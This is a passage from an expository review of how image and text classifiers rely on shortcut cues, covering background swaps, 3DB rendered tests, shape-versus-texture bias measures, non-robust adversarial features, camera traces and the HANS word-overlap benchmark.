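Larger training sets have not reliably reduced the background gap. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) ran the ImageNet-9 test on several newer networks. A medium-sized vision transformer trained on ImageNet had a gap of 5.4 points. SWAG, a network of the same size first trained on 3.6 billion images, had a gap of 10.4 points when the researchers retrained only its decision layer, but 4.4 when they retrained the whole network. A larger version of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, had a gap of 3.7 points.

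*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that DINOv2 transformers had larger gaps than standard networks trained on ImageNet. The paper's own design, which finds the object and masks the rest of the picture, had the smallest reported gap, 2.4.

Some recent comparisons are harder to interpret. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that accuracy drops by 5.95 points for its own method, and by 6.57 and 7.03 points for two others, when the original pictures are given same-class backgrounds. It attributes these drops to background sensitivity, but this comparison mainly shows the effect of editing the pictures.

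Averages can also hide large differences between classes. Karl Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers. Li used half of the classifiers to compare accuracy on each combination with accuracy on the same object against plain grey. Putting aeroplanes in front of buildings lowered these classifiers' accuracy by 51 points on average, while putting them in front of clouds lowered it by 4. For dogs, no background lowered accuracy by more than about 2 points.

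Li then used those results to choose the hardest *pairing*, which gives each kind of object a different kind of background, and tested it on the other 20 classifiers with new photographs. As a control, he pasted each object back into its own photograph, and he excluded six classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800 as a result. The remaining 14 averaged 50.3% correct on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. Two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, accounted for most of the difference. Since Li chose the pairing without using these 14 classifiers, the result suggests that different networks share some of the same weaknesses.

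In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how accuracy changes as the mismatch between object and background grows, rather than comparing only matching and mismatched backgrounds. They defined the distance between two classes by comparing their weights in the decision layers of ten networks. They then pasted objects into 1,137 scenes whose original objects they had removed with image-filling software. Accuracy fell steadily with distance for all 35 models they tested, including CLIP, by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar backgrounds to the least similar. The trend remained after they allowed for the object's position and size and for visible edges around it. However, distances based on a dictionary of word meanings gave a different curve.

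### Building scenes in 3DB

Background swaps work on flat photographs, so they cannot turn a mug to show its inside. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, present software that builds a scene in three dimensions and then makes a picture of it. A test goes through six stages:

1. The user collects 3D models of objects that the classifier should recognise, and environments to place them in. The environments also provide the lighting.
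2. The user selects *controls*, the factors to vary. Some change the scene before the software renders it, such as the object's position or the camera's distance. Others alter the finished picture. Users can also program new controls.
3. A *search policy* decides which combinations of settings to try. The simplest, a grid search, tries every combination of a list of values.
4. Blender, a 3D graphics program, renders each scene. A complicated one takes about 15 seconds, so the software divides the work among many processors.
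5. The classifier labels each picture, and a logging program stores the prediction with the settings that produced the scene.
6. A dashboard shows the failures, the results for each object and the trends across all objects. The user can plot accuracy against any two controls while holding the others fixed.

Because the object and background are rendered as one scene, the light and shadows match and there are no cut edges. Leclerc and colleagues used 3DB to examine a ResNet-18 that scored 69.8% on ImageNet. They reproduced several earlier findings, including one about texture, which they tested by covering household objects in animal skins.

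### The mug investigation

3DB can record which point on the object's surface each pixel shows. Leclerc and colleagues used these records to compute the network's accuracy on pictures that showed a given part of a mug. Accuracy was lower when the inside of the mug was visible. The inside did not necessarily cause the errors, because pictures that show it are also taken from an unusual angle.

The researchers noticed that the mugs in ImageNet's training pictures usually contained coffee. They suspected that the network partly relied on the contents to recognise the mug. To test this, they programmed a control that fills the mug with water, milk and coffee in chosen proportions. They then ran a grid search over the mixtures from viewpoints that showed the inside of the mug, keeping everything else unchanged.

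The network's prediction stayed the same across all the liquids for only 20.7% of viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Adding water shifted its predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One researcher went from the suspicion to these results in less than a day.

The experiment provides good evidence that the liquid affects the prediction, but the 20.7% figure overstates how often it does, because a single change anywhere in the grid disqualifies a viewpoint. If 20 mixtures each had an independent 7.5% chance of changing the prediction, only about 21% of viewpoints would keep the same prediction throughout. This mug was also hard for the network to recognise. It did so in only 13.4% of simple views on a white background, compared with 42% of ImageNet's mug photographs, and a small alteration may change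 a prediction that is already uncertain.

The results also don't show which property of the coffee the network responded to. The liquids differ in colour and brightness, so a mug with a dark inside might have worked as well as a full one. A further control using an empty mug painted brown inside could separate these explanations.

### Comparing simulations with photographs

A network may respond to rendering flaws that are absent from real photographs. To check for this, Leclerc and colleagues furnished a studio, built a 3D model of it, and tested the network on simulated objects in different positions and orientations. For each object, they chose five simulated scenes that the network got right and five that it got wrong. They then recreated these scenes in the real studio and photographed them, using a phone app that laid the simulated picture over the camera's view to help align the object.

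The network was right on both the simulated scene and its photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. A network that got every photograph right would have matched the simulated results in only 50%, because the researchers chose the scenes so that half were failures in simulation. The 85% is therefore good evidence that most of the simulated failures also occur in real photographs. It does not measure how common such failures are, because the researchers set the proportion.

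Agreement tended to be weaker for metallic objects, such as a hammer and a drill, than for a bowl, a mug or a sandal. The scanning method used for some objects cannot capture how metal reflects light and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that better surface models would help, but did not test this. With ten scenes per object, one disagreement changes an object's agreement rate by ten percentage points, so the object rankings are uncertain.

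The check also covered only one room and one network, and it varied the objects' positions rather than the liquids. It makes the mug result more believable but doesn't confirm it.

### Factors that act together

Changing a background can change more than one factor at once. Leclerc and colleagues placed a mug in 408 environments and found that accuracy was highest among skies, fields and mountains, and lowest indoors and in cities. If the network had used the background as a clue, it should have done better indoors, where people keep mugs. Accuracy also fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so clutter seems to have mattered more.

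Accuracy may fall after a background swap because the new scene suggests another class or because it makes the object harder to pick out. The wrong answers can help show which. If the classifier labels camels on grass as "cow", it is probably using the grass as a clue, whereas a scatter of unrelated answers suggests that clutter is hiding the object. Using the same collection of backgrounds for every class, as Li did, keeps the total amount of clutter equal across classes.

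Some failures appear only when factors are combined. The network usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but not in one brightly lit mountain scene. Testing each factor separately could miss that failure. However, testing every combination of five controls with ten settings each requires 100,000 scenes, compared with about 50 if the user varies one control at a time.

### When reducing one shortcut exposes another

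Two shortcuts can also interact during training. Li and colleagues created UrbanCars, a set of pictures for testing whether a network can tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car each matched the car's type in 95% of training pictures. A city car, for example, usually stood in an alley beside a fire hydrant.

They trained ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups of pictures on which the network does badly. GroupDRO needs labels for the suspected shortcuts. The table shows how many points accuracy dropped, compared with ordinary pictures, when one or both cues did not match the car.

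| Training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for the background reduced that gap but more than doubled the gap for the second object, and correcting for the object had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues named this after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They conclude that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on others.

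Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives an explanation that does not require greater reliance. In his simplified model, each cue adds to the score if it matches the label and subtracts from it if it does not. Suppose the car's shape is worth 2 points, the background 2.5 and the second object 1.5. For a car on an unusual background beside the usual object, the total is

2 − 2.5 + 1.5 = 1

so the network is right. If training removes its use of the second object, the total becomes 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the network is wrong. The background still counts for 2.5 points, but the object no longer helps to outweigh it. When both cues are unusual, the total improves from −2 to −0.5.

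The UrbanCars results fit this account, because accuracy on pictures where both cues were unusual improved even as one of the single-cue gaps widened. Alavi found the same pattern with photographs of birds, where the background and a watermark were both shortcuts. Training the network to ignore the background lowered its accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was unusual from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised its accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. A wider gap alone is therefore weak evidence that reliance has increased. To measure reliance, a builder should change the cue and record how far the score moves, both before and after retraining.

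Li and colleagues found the effect on ImageNet as well, though the evidence there is weaker. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test picture, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. In separate tests, retraining the decision layer on pictures with altered textures raised the background gap from 5.19 to 5.66 points. It also raised the gain on watermarked cartons from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the six-point increase is three pictures.

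Someone had to notice the watermark before anyone could test for it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that such tests can confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts, not that it uses meaningful features instead.

### Edits made by generative models

Image generators can change a picture from a written instruction, so tests no longer always need a cut-out or a 3D model. Alavi tried to automate the whole process. His system uses language models to suggest how pictures that a classifier gets wrong, or that are hard for it, differ from ones it gets right with high confidence. An image editor then changes the suspected feature, and another model checks the result.

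The system often named the right shortcut, but the editor often failed to change it. Depending on the dataset, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the check had changed the true background. Such failures make a classifier look less reliant on the background than it is. If changing the background would lower accuracy by 50 points and only 30% of the edits work, the measured drop will be about 15 points.

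An edit can also alter the object itself. Alavi tested a network that learned to make its own edits, and the network painted over the object. CLIP, the automatic checker, still accepted 79% to 92% of these edits. A builder therefore needs to inspect a random sample of accepted edits instead of trusting an automatic check.

The choice of control matters here too. Alavi first compared edits of suspected shortcuts with small, harmless pixel changes. He also tested placebo edits, which replaced a feature with another of the same kind, such as one water scene with another. Against the pixel-change control, 10 of 30 placebo edits also appeared to reveal a shortcut. When he used placebo edits as the control, these false findings disappeared.

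Even a perfect edit can fail to reveal a shortcut if other features support the same answer. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted shortcuts. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the predicted class, because the others still supported the original prediction. In three of five runs, a test that counted changed predictions found none of the eight. Measuring changes in the class score found all of them.

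Other methods use the classifier to guide the edit towards a small, realistic change that alters its prediction. Many use a diffusion model, which creates a picture by gradually removing noise. *Back to the Feature* (2025) describes how ordinary classifiers often steer the diffusion model towards meaningless noise that changes the prediction. Developers can add a second classifier that resists such noise, but the edit then depends on both classifiers, and developers cannot be sure which one uses the altered feature.

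*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second classifier by using an attribution map to choose the region to edit. But if the map marks the wrong region, the editor will leave the shortcut unchanged.

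## Which visual cues image classifiers use

A photograph of a cow contains many cues besides the pasture, including the cow's outline, the shape of its horns and legs, and its coat's texture and colour. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about which of these cues convolutional networks mainly rely on, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measure this reliance.

### The cue-conflict test

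Robert Geirhos and colleagues started the dispute in 2019 with a test in which an object's shape and texture indicate different classes. They used neural style transfer, software that redraws one picture in the style of another, to make images such as an aeroplane covered in the pattern of a clock. The software uses a neural network's activations to combine what the network detects at each position in the first picture with information about which patterns tend to occur together in the second, regardless of where they appear.

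Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe the test set. It has 1,280 pictures in 16 broad classes, made from 160 source pictures for shape and 48 for texture. The score is the *shape bias*:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of pictures the network assigns to the shape's class, and n_t is the number it assigns to the texture's class. Pictures assigned to any other class don't count, so a network that assigns 200 pictures to the shape's class, 600 to the texture's class and 480 to other classes has a shape bias of 200 / (200 + 600) = 0.25.

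An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.23, so 77% of its counted answers follow texture, whereas people mostly follow shape. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and that a stronger preference for shape is associated with better performance.

### Animal skins on household objects

Leclerc and colleagues created the same kind of conflict with 3DB, their software for rendering test scenes. They programmed a control that replaces an object's surface, and used it to cover objects such as a mug, a hammer and a banana in seven animal skins, including zebra and crocodile. They count eight objects and 56 combinations, although a footnote lists ten objects. They rendered each combination in various poses and ran a ResNet-18 on the images.

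On pictures that the network had classified correctly with the original surface, every new texture the researchers tried cut accuracy by 90 to 95%. This drop does not by itself show that the network relies more on texture than on other cues. A zebra-striped hammer is a strange object, which could also explain the drop, and the experiment had no control such as a hammer with a different but ordinary finish.

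The wrong answers are better evidence because they matched the animal skin more often than the object. One exception was the pitcher, which the network most often called a vase. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in ImageNet vary so much in texture that the network had to learn their shape. If so, a network can rely on texture for some classes and shape for others, which a single score for the whole network would not show.

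### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise several objections to the cue-conflict test. The transferred texture also carries colour and pieces of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, so the texture's class takes up more of the picture than the shape's. People in the original experiment chose answers from silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. When cues conflict, a network might follow the more conspicuous one even if it doesn't depend on that cue in ordinary photographs.

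Burgert and colleagues therefore weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains:

relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue suppressed / accuracy on the original pictures

Cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles and shuffling them disrupts global shape, the object's overall outline. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shape, the form of the object's parts. A bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, weakens texture. Converting the picture to greyscale removes colour.

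The experiment used 50 pictures from each of 16 classes, most of which a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, then picked a class from an alphabetical list of names instead of from icons. Each person saw only one version of any picture. The networks classified the same pictures.

| Percentage of original accuracy kept | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
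|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

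The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was weak and 83% without global shape. Without local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76% of theirs. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test may have made this look like a preference for texture.

Training made a large difference. The same ResNet-50 architecture kept 62% without local shape after a modern training procedure that ran longer and altered the training images more heavily. That is close to the plain vision transformer's 64%, so transformers are not inherently better at using shape. CLIP came closest to people on shape and texture, while EfficientNet was slightly closer on colour. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 still depended heavily on local shape despite modern training.

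Some of the improvement may come from training on altered images. Burgert and colleagues note that common data augmentations resemble their tests. For example, Cutout blanks out squares of an image, and a network trained with it may do better on shuffled tiles without using shape any differently.

The tests also removed unequal amounts of texture and shape. In the researchers' own checks on 800 ImageNet pictures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, as measured by local variation and fine detail, while shuffling 36 tiles left only about 18% of the shape, as measured by edges and gradients. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the filter seems to have been milder. ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy with about half the texture left, and could lose much more with none. The shuffled tiles also have sharp borders, which may themselves reduce a network's accuracy.

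### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues ran the same tests on five datasets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. They used ResNet-50 throughout. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 1 means the network's ordinary accuracy:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy with the cue suppressed − chance) / (ordinary accuracy − chance)

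If a ten-class network drops from 90% to 50%, its rescaled accuracy is 40/80, or 0.5.

On everyday photographs, disrupting shape reduced accuracy the most, while smoothing texture and removing colour had little effect. On medical images, removing colour reduced accuracy substantially for most datasets, though not for chest X-rays, which have no colour. Texture mattered moderately for images of tissue and blood cells and very little for images of skin and the retina. The networks for satellite images relied on texture more than the others, and removing colour also reduced their accuracy considerably.

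These differences fit the tasks, since fields and housing estates look like textures from above and doctors use colour to diagnose some skin and tissue samples. Someone building a classifier for medical or satellite images therefore cannot assume that a finding about ImageNet networks applies to it. Strong reliance on texture or colour also does not indicate a shortcut when the classifier is meant to use those features.

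### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues criticise the cue-conflict test further and propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. They point out that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that names the shape on 8% of pictures and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 8/10, or 0.8. A network with 80% and 20% also scores 0.8, although it recognises both cues ten times as often. The score can also rise because the network gets worse at recognising texture.

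Limiting the permitted answers can also distort the measured shape bias. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, but the test allows only "cat" and "dog", the test records "cat". With all of ImageNet's labels allowed, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict pictures on average and the texture in 21%. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages imply a shape bias of 0.16 with all labels and 0.40 with restricted labels, for the same networks and pictures.

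In a survey by Kim and colleagues, people identified the shape in 78% of cue-conflict pictures but the texture in only 42%. People who classify these pictures by shape may do so partly because they can't identify the texture.

For REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues chose ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. They collected 300 images for each class and turned each image into a picture with a single cue:

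- For shape, software isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours as white lines on black.
- For texture, software cuts patches of four sizes from the object's interior, avoiding its outline, and rearranges them.

People identified the shape in 99% of the pictures made for shape and the texture in 87% of those made for texture. Convolutional networks averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture with all labels allowed.

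The main measure is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the right label in the network's full list of predictions:

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ_i 1/r_i

If the correct label ranks first, second and fourth on three pictures, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58. Kim and colleagues compute sensitivity separately for shape and texture. They also report a preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. This preference is still a ratio, but readers can see the two sensitivities used to calculate it.

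On this benchmark an ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, which is practically no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. An experiment on compressed networks shows why it matters to measure sensitivity to shape and texture separately. Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of the values stored in several ResNets from 32 bits down to 2. The networks became less accurate and less sensitive to both shape and texture, yet their cue-conflict results showed a growing preference for shape.

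### How far the new benchmark settles the matter

To validate REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50 models that differed only in training. They expected four families of training methods to increase the preference for shape, and a fifth, *adversarial training*, to change neither preference. Adversarial training teaches the network to withstand tiny alterations designed to cause errors. REFINED-BIAS gave the expected result for all five families. The cue-conflict test detected no significant change for two of the first four, and measured a large shift towards shape for adversarial training.

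This check evaluates a benchmark by whether its results match what its designers expected. The expectation about adversarial training is especially questionable, because such training discourages a network from using fine, fragile patterns, so a shift towards larger forms would not be surprising.

Kim and colleagues apply the same check to the suppression test of Burgert and colleagues. The test pointed towards texture for networks trained to use shape. They also argue that it doesn't fully account for low-level texture and still relies on ratios. The texture objection has some merit, since the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture. The objection to ratios matters less here, because all the networks had similar accuracy on the original pictures, between 86% and 95%. Burgert and colleagues designed their test to measure loss, so a preference score calculated from it may not mean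 much.

REFINED-BIAS measures shape on some classes, such as hourglasses, and texture on others, such as strawberries, so a difference between the two scores may partly reflect how hard each set of classes is. Its images of white lines on black are also very different from the photographs the networks trained on.

### Preference and loss are different quantities

The conflict and suppression results for ResNet-50 can both be correct. Suppose a classifier gives a class 3 points for matching texture and 2 points for matching shape, and predicts the class with the most points. For a bear with the texture of a clock, "clock" gets 3 points and "bear" gets 2, so the classifier always follows the texture and its shape bias is 0. But if the texture is removed from an ordinary picture of a bear, "bear" still has 2 points and the other classes have none, so accuracy does not fall.

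A cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two cues point to different classes, and a suppression test measures how much the network relies on a cue when the others still support the right answer. Pictures with a single cue, as in REFINED-BIAS, show whether that cue is enough for the network to classify the image. The 3DB experiment was a conflict test, so it shows that an animal-skin texture can override an object's shape. Rendering the same mug in plain grey would have come closer to testing whether the network can recognize it without texture.

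Which test suits a classifier depends on how its builder expects it to fail. A conflict test is useful if the images may show misleading surfaces, such as a patterned cover on a car, and suppression is useful if they will be blurred or colourless.

The newer work does not support the general claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. Researchers still disagree about how to distinguish texture from local shape. Burgert and colleagues count fine surface detail as texture, while Kim and colleagues require a pattern that repeats at several scales. Researchers also disagree about which bias helps accuracy. On the cue-conflict test, the more accurate networks are biased towards texture when they differ only in training, and towards shape when they differ only in architecture. On REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues find that networks better able to use both cues are more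 accurate, but this correlation across existing networks doesn't show that better use of either cue improves accuracy.

### Useful features that people cannot see

Shape, texture and colour all have names, and a person can check for them in a picture. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks also use features without either property. In their definition from the first section, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, where the label y is +1 or −1. It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees with the label after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to each picture, so that for some γ above zero,

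average of [lowest y·f(x + δ) over the permitted δ] ≥ γ

The permitted changes are usually too small for people to notice. Suppose a measure of furriness averages 0.8 on ordinary pictures and the worst permitted change lowers that average to 0.7. The feature is robust because it still points to the right class. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels might average 0.5 but fall to −0.7, because many tiny changes add up. Ilyas and colleagues call this kind of feature useful but *non-robust*, since it points to the right class on ordinary pictures and the wrong one after the change.

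Ordinary training doesn't distinguish robust from non-robust features, since both reduce the loss. The relabelling experiment from the first section tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify real pictures. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network only on slightly altered pictures, with labels that looked wrong but matched the alterations, and then tested it on unaltered pictures. They chose the new labels either at random or by a fixed rule, such as replacing each picture's class with the next one in the list.

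They ran both versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set for the new network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

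The fixed-rule version is the harder test. If every dog is labeled "frog" in training, a network that learns what dogs look like will wrongly call every dog in the test a frog. The network scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, so it learned much of the faint pattern even though the visible features led to a different answer.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until the two produced matching deep features in an adversarially trained network. A network trained normally on the new pictures was accurate and withstood small alterations much better than usual, so vulnerability to such alterations depends partly on the training data.

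### Replies to the experiment

Several researchers published replies in the journal *Distill*. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the alterations might also contain faint traces of visible features. When labels are assigned at random, a dog is as likely to be labelled "cat" as anything else, so its visible features initially carry no information about the label. Pushing the picture towards "cat" may make it very slightly more cat-like, and a new network could learn from that.

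Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures using only ten features that he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy in the random-label version, so visible features may explain a sizeable part of that result. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, although Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10. In the fixed-rule version, his classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. He found no leakage of robust features there and thought it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy.

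Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some small alterations carry no useful feature. He searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These fooled the target network 99.3% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for standard alterations. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his alterations, the new network scored 2.8% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 33.2% for standard alterations.

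He also trained a network to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with no other real difference between the classes. A tenth of the training labels were wrong. After the network had memorised the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 flipped almost all its predictions, although a simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9. The pictures contained no fragile feature, so the weakness came from overfitting.

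Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed non-robust features explain every such failure. They also noted that Nakkiran's alterations did not fool other networks, and that a new network learned nothing from them. This supports their view that when an alteration fools several networks, it does so because those networks have learned the same feature.

People may be able to see these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would choose. They did well above chance on most of the images. But guessing from a list of labels is much easier than noticing an unexpected feature in a picture that looks normal.

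### Traces of the camera

Some invisible cues are traces that cameras and image-processing software leave in the pixels. Ramos and colleagues reported in 2025 that *vision encoders*, which extract image features that other software can use, pick up these traces. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) investigates why.

In one study, linear classifiers used an encoder's deep features to predict details of a picture's origin, such as the make of camera, the aperture, and the settings of the JPEG format, which discards fine detail to save space. Their accuracy was well above chance for encoders trained on ImageNet.

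As with grass in a network's activations, this shows only that the information is present. To test whether it affects the results, Stojnić and colleagues classified each test picture by the labels of the most similar training pictures. In one condition, training pictures of the right class had the same JPEG settings as the test picture and all others had different settings. In the other condition, they reversed this. The difference in accuracy between the conditions measures how much the settings, rather than the content, affect which pictures the encoder represents as similar.

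Stojnić and colleagues propose that encoders learn these traces because they correlate with the subject. In LAION, a collection of captioned web images, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They tested this explanation by adding a similar correlation to ImageNet. They assigned each class one of 22 JPEG settings, then saved a chosen share of its pictures with that setting and the rest with random ones. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset.

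As the link grew stronger, the JPEG settings became easier to predict from the network's features and interfered more with its classifications. With strong links, its accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures that had the same link, so using the shortcut would have raised its score on an i.i.d. test. Resizing, camera make and aperture also became easier to predict from the features, although the researchers had changed only the JPEG settings. The network seems to have become more sensitive to low-level traces in general.

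A similar experiment used three sets of 6.4 million LAION images and varied how strongly an image's topic was linked to its camera settings. Camera differences interfered more with encoders trained on the set with the strongest link, and tended to interfere less with those trained on the set with the weakest. Results for predicting the camera settings themselves were less clear.

In ordinary ImageNet training, the effect is modest. In a test that deliberately lined up image-processing traces with the classes, JPEG settings changed accuracy by 2.0 points and resizing by 6.1 for a network trained on computer-generated pictures. Stojnić and colleagues describe this network as comparable to one trained on the original ImageNet. The link between traces and classes could be much stronger than in ImageNet when each class comes from a different source, such as scans from two hospitals.

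Randomly changing the colours of training images, converting them to greyscale and blurring them made ResNet-50 much less sensitive to the traces. Its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. The researchers link such gains to reduced reliance on the traces, but the alterations also discourage the model from relying on visible colour and texture, which sketches lack.

Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer to encoders that were already trained, and trained the layer to hide the JPEG settings. The layer also reduced sensitivity to other traces. In the UrbanCars experiments, by contrast, correcting for one cue widened the gap for another.

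### When a person has to recognise the feature

Heatmaps, clusters of pictures and written descriptions all rely on a person to recognise what the network responded to. An accurate heatmap may mark a cow's flank because of a faint pattern in those pixels, but the person looking at it will conclude that the network recognises cows by their bodies. Ilyas and colleagues argue that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network while the network relies on such patterns. Methods that make an explanation look more sensible may hide features that the network uses. They think the remedy has to start with the network's training.

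Slice discovery has a similar weakness. If a classifier often fails on pictures from one type of phone, software may group those pictures correctly, but a person looking through them may see nothing in common or pick out a coincidental similarity. In this case, the builder can learn more by comparing the camera and compression settings recorded in the files than by looking at the pictures.

Editing tests can also change invisible cues by accident. Cutting out a cow, pasting it onto sand and saving the result may alter the compression traces as well as the background, so the control picture needs to go through the same software with the same settings. In suppression tests, a filter that smooths away visible texture also weakens faint patterns and camera traces, so some of the accuracy that ResNet-50 lost without texture may have depended on these invisible cues.

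A builder can measure how much a classifier relies on compression traces, even invisible ones, by saving the same pictures at several compression levels and recording how the class scores change. This kind of test works only for traces someone has thought of. For non-robust features without a known cause, a builder can search for small alterations that change the prediction, then try them on separately trained networks. Alterations that also change those networks' predictions are more likely to involve a real feature of the data, but the builder still won't know what that feature is.

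## Testing word and phrase cues in text classifiers

A builder can replace one word in a text without changing the others. The edit leaves no artifacts, and a short program can confirm that the old word is gone. For example, to test whether a sentiment classifier relies on place names, the builder can change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet and compare the two scores.

A small edit made to test a word cue can change the text's meaning. Deleting "not" from "The food is not good" reverses the true label, so a classifier should change its answer. Replacing "never" with "rarely" softens a claim, perhaps enough to change the label. Swapping the nouns in "The student read the book" produces the nonsensical "The book read the student," and a classifier may react to the oddity instead of the word order. A good edit must therefore keep the text natural and have a known effect on the true label.

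### Word overlap in inference models

One of the best-known tests concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). The usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A classifier could label this pair correctly just by checking that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but the same rule would give the wrong answer if the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge".

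McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, expected classifiers to learn this rule from MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 pairs. They found 2,158 pairs that supported the rule and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a classifier could classify them correctly with a separate rule about negation.

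The researchers used templates to write 30,000 new pairs, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half the pairs. The nouns and verbs go together plausibly in any order, so a classifier can't find the answer by spotting implausible sentences. The table shows results for the language model BERT after training on MNLI. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. Guessing would score 50% in either column.

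| Hypothesis taken from the premise | Example that is not an entailment | Right on entailments | Right on non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Consecutive words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

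Some of these sentences are hard for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on entailments and non-entailments, while nearly all of BERT's errors were on one of the two.

McCoy and colleagues describe BERT's results on HANS as consistent with the word-overlap rule. The results don't prove that BERT used the rule, because every sentence pair in HANS has complete overlap. A classifier that labeled any short, formulaic sentence "entailment" would get similar scores.

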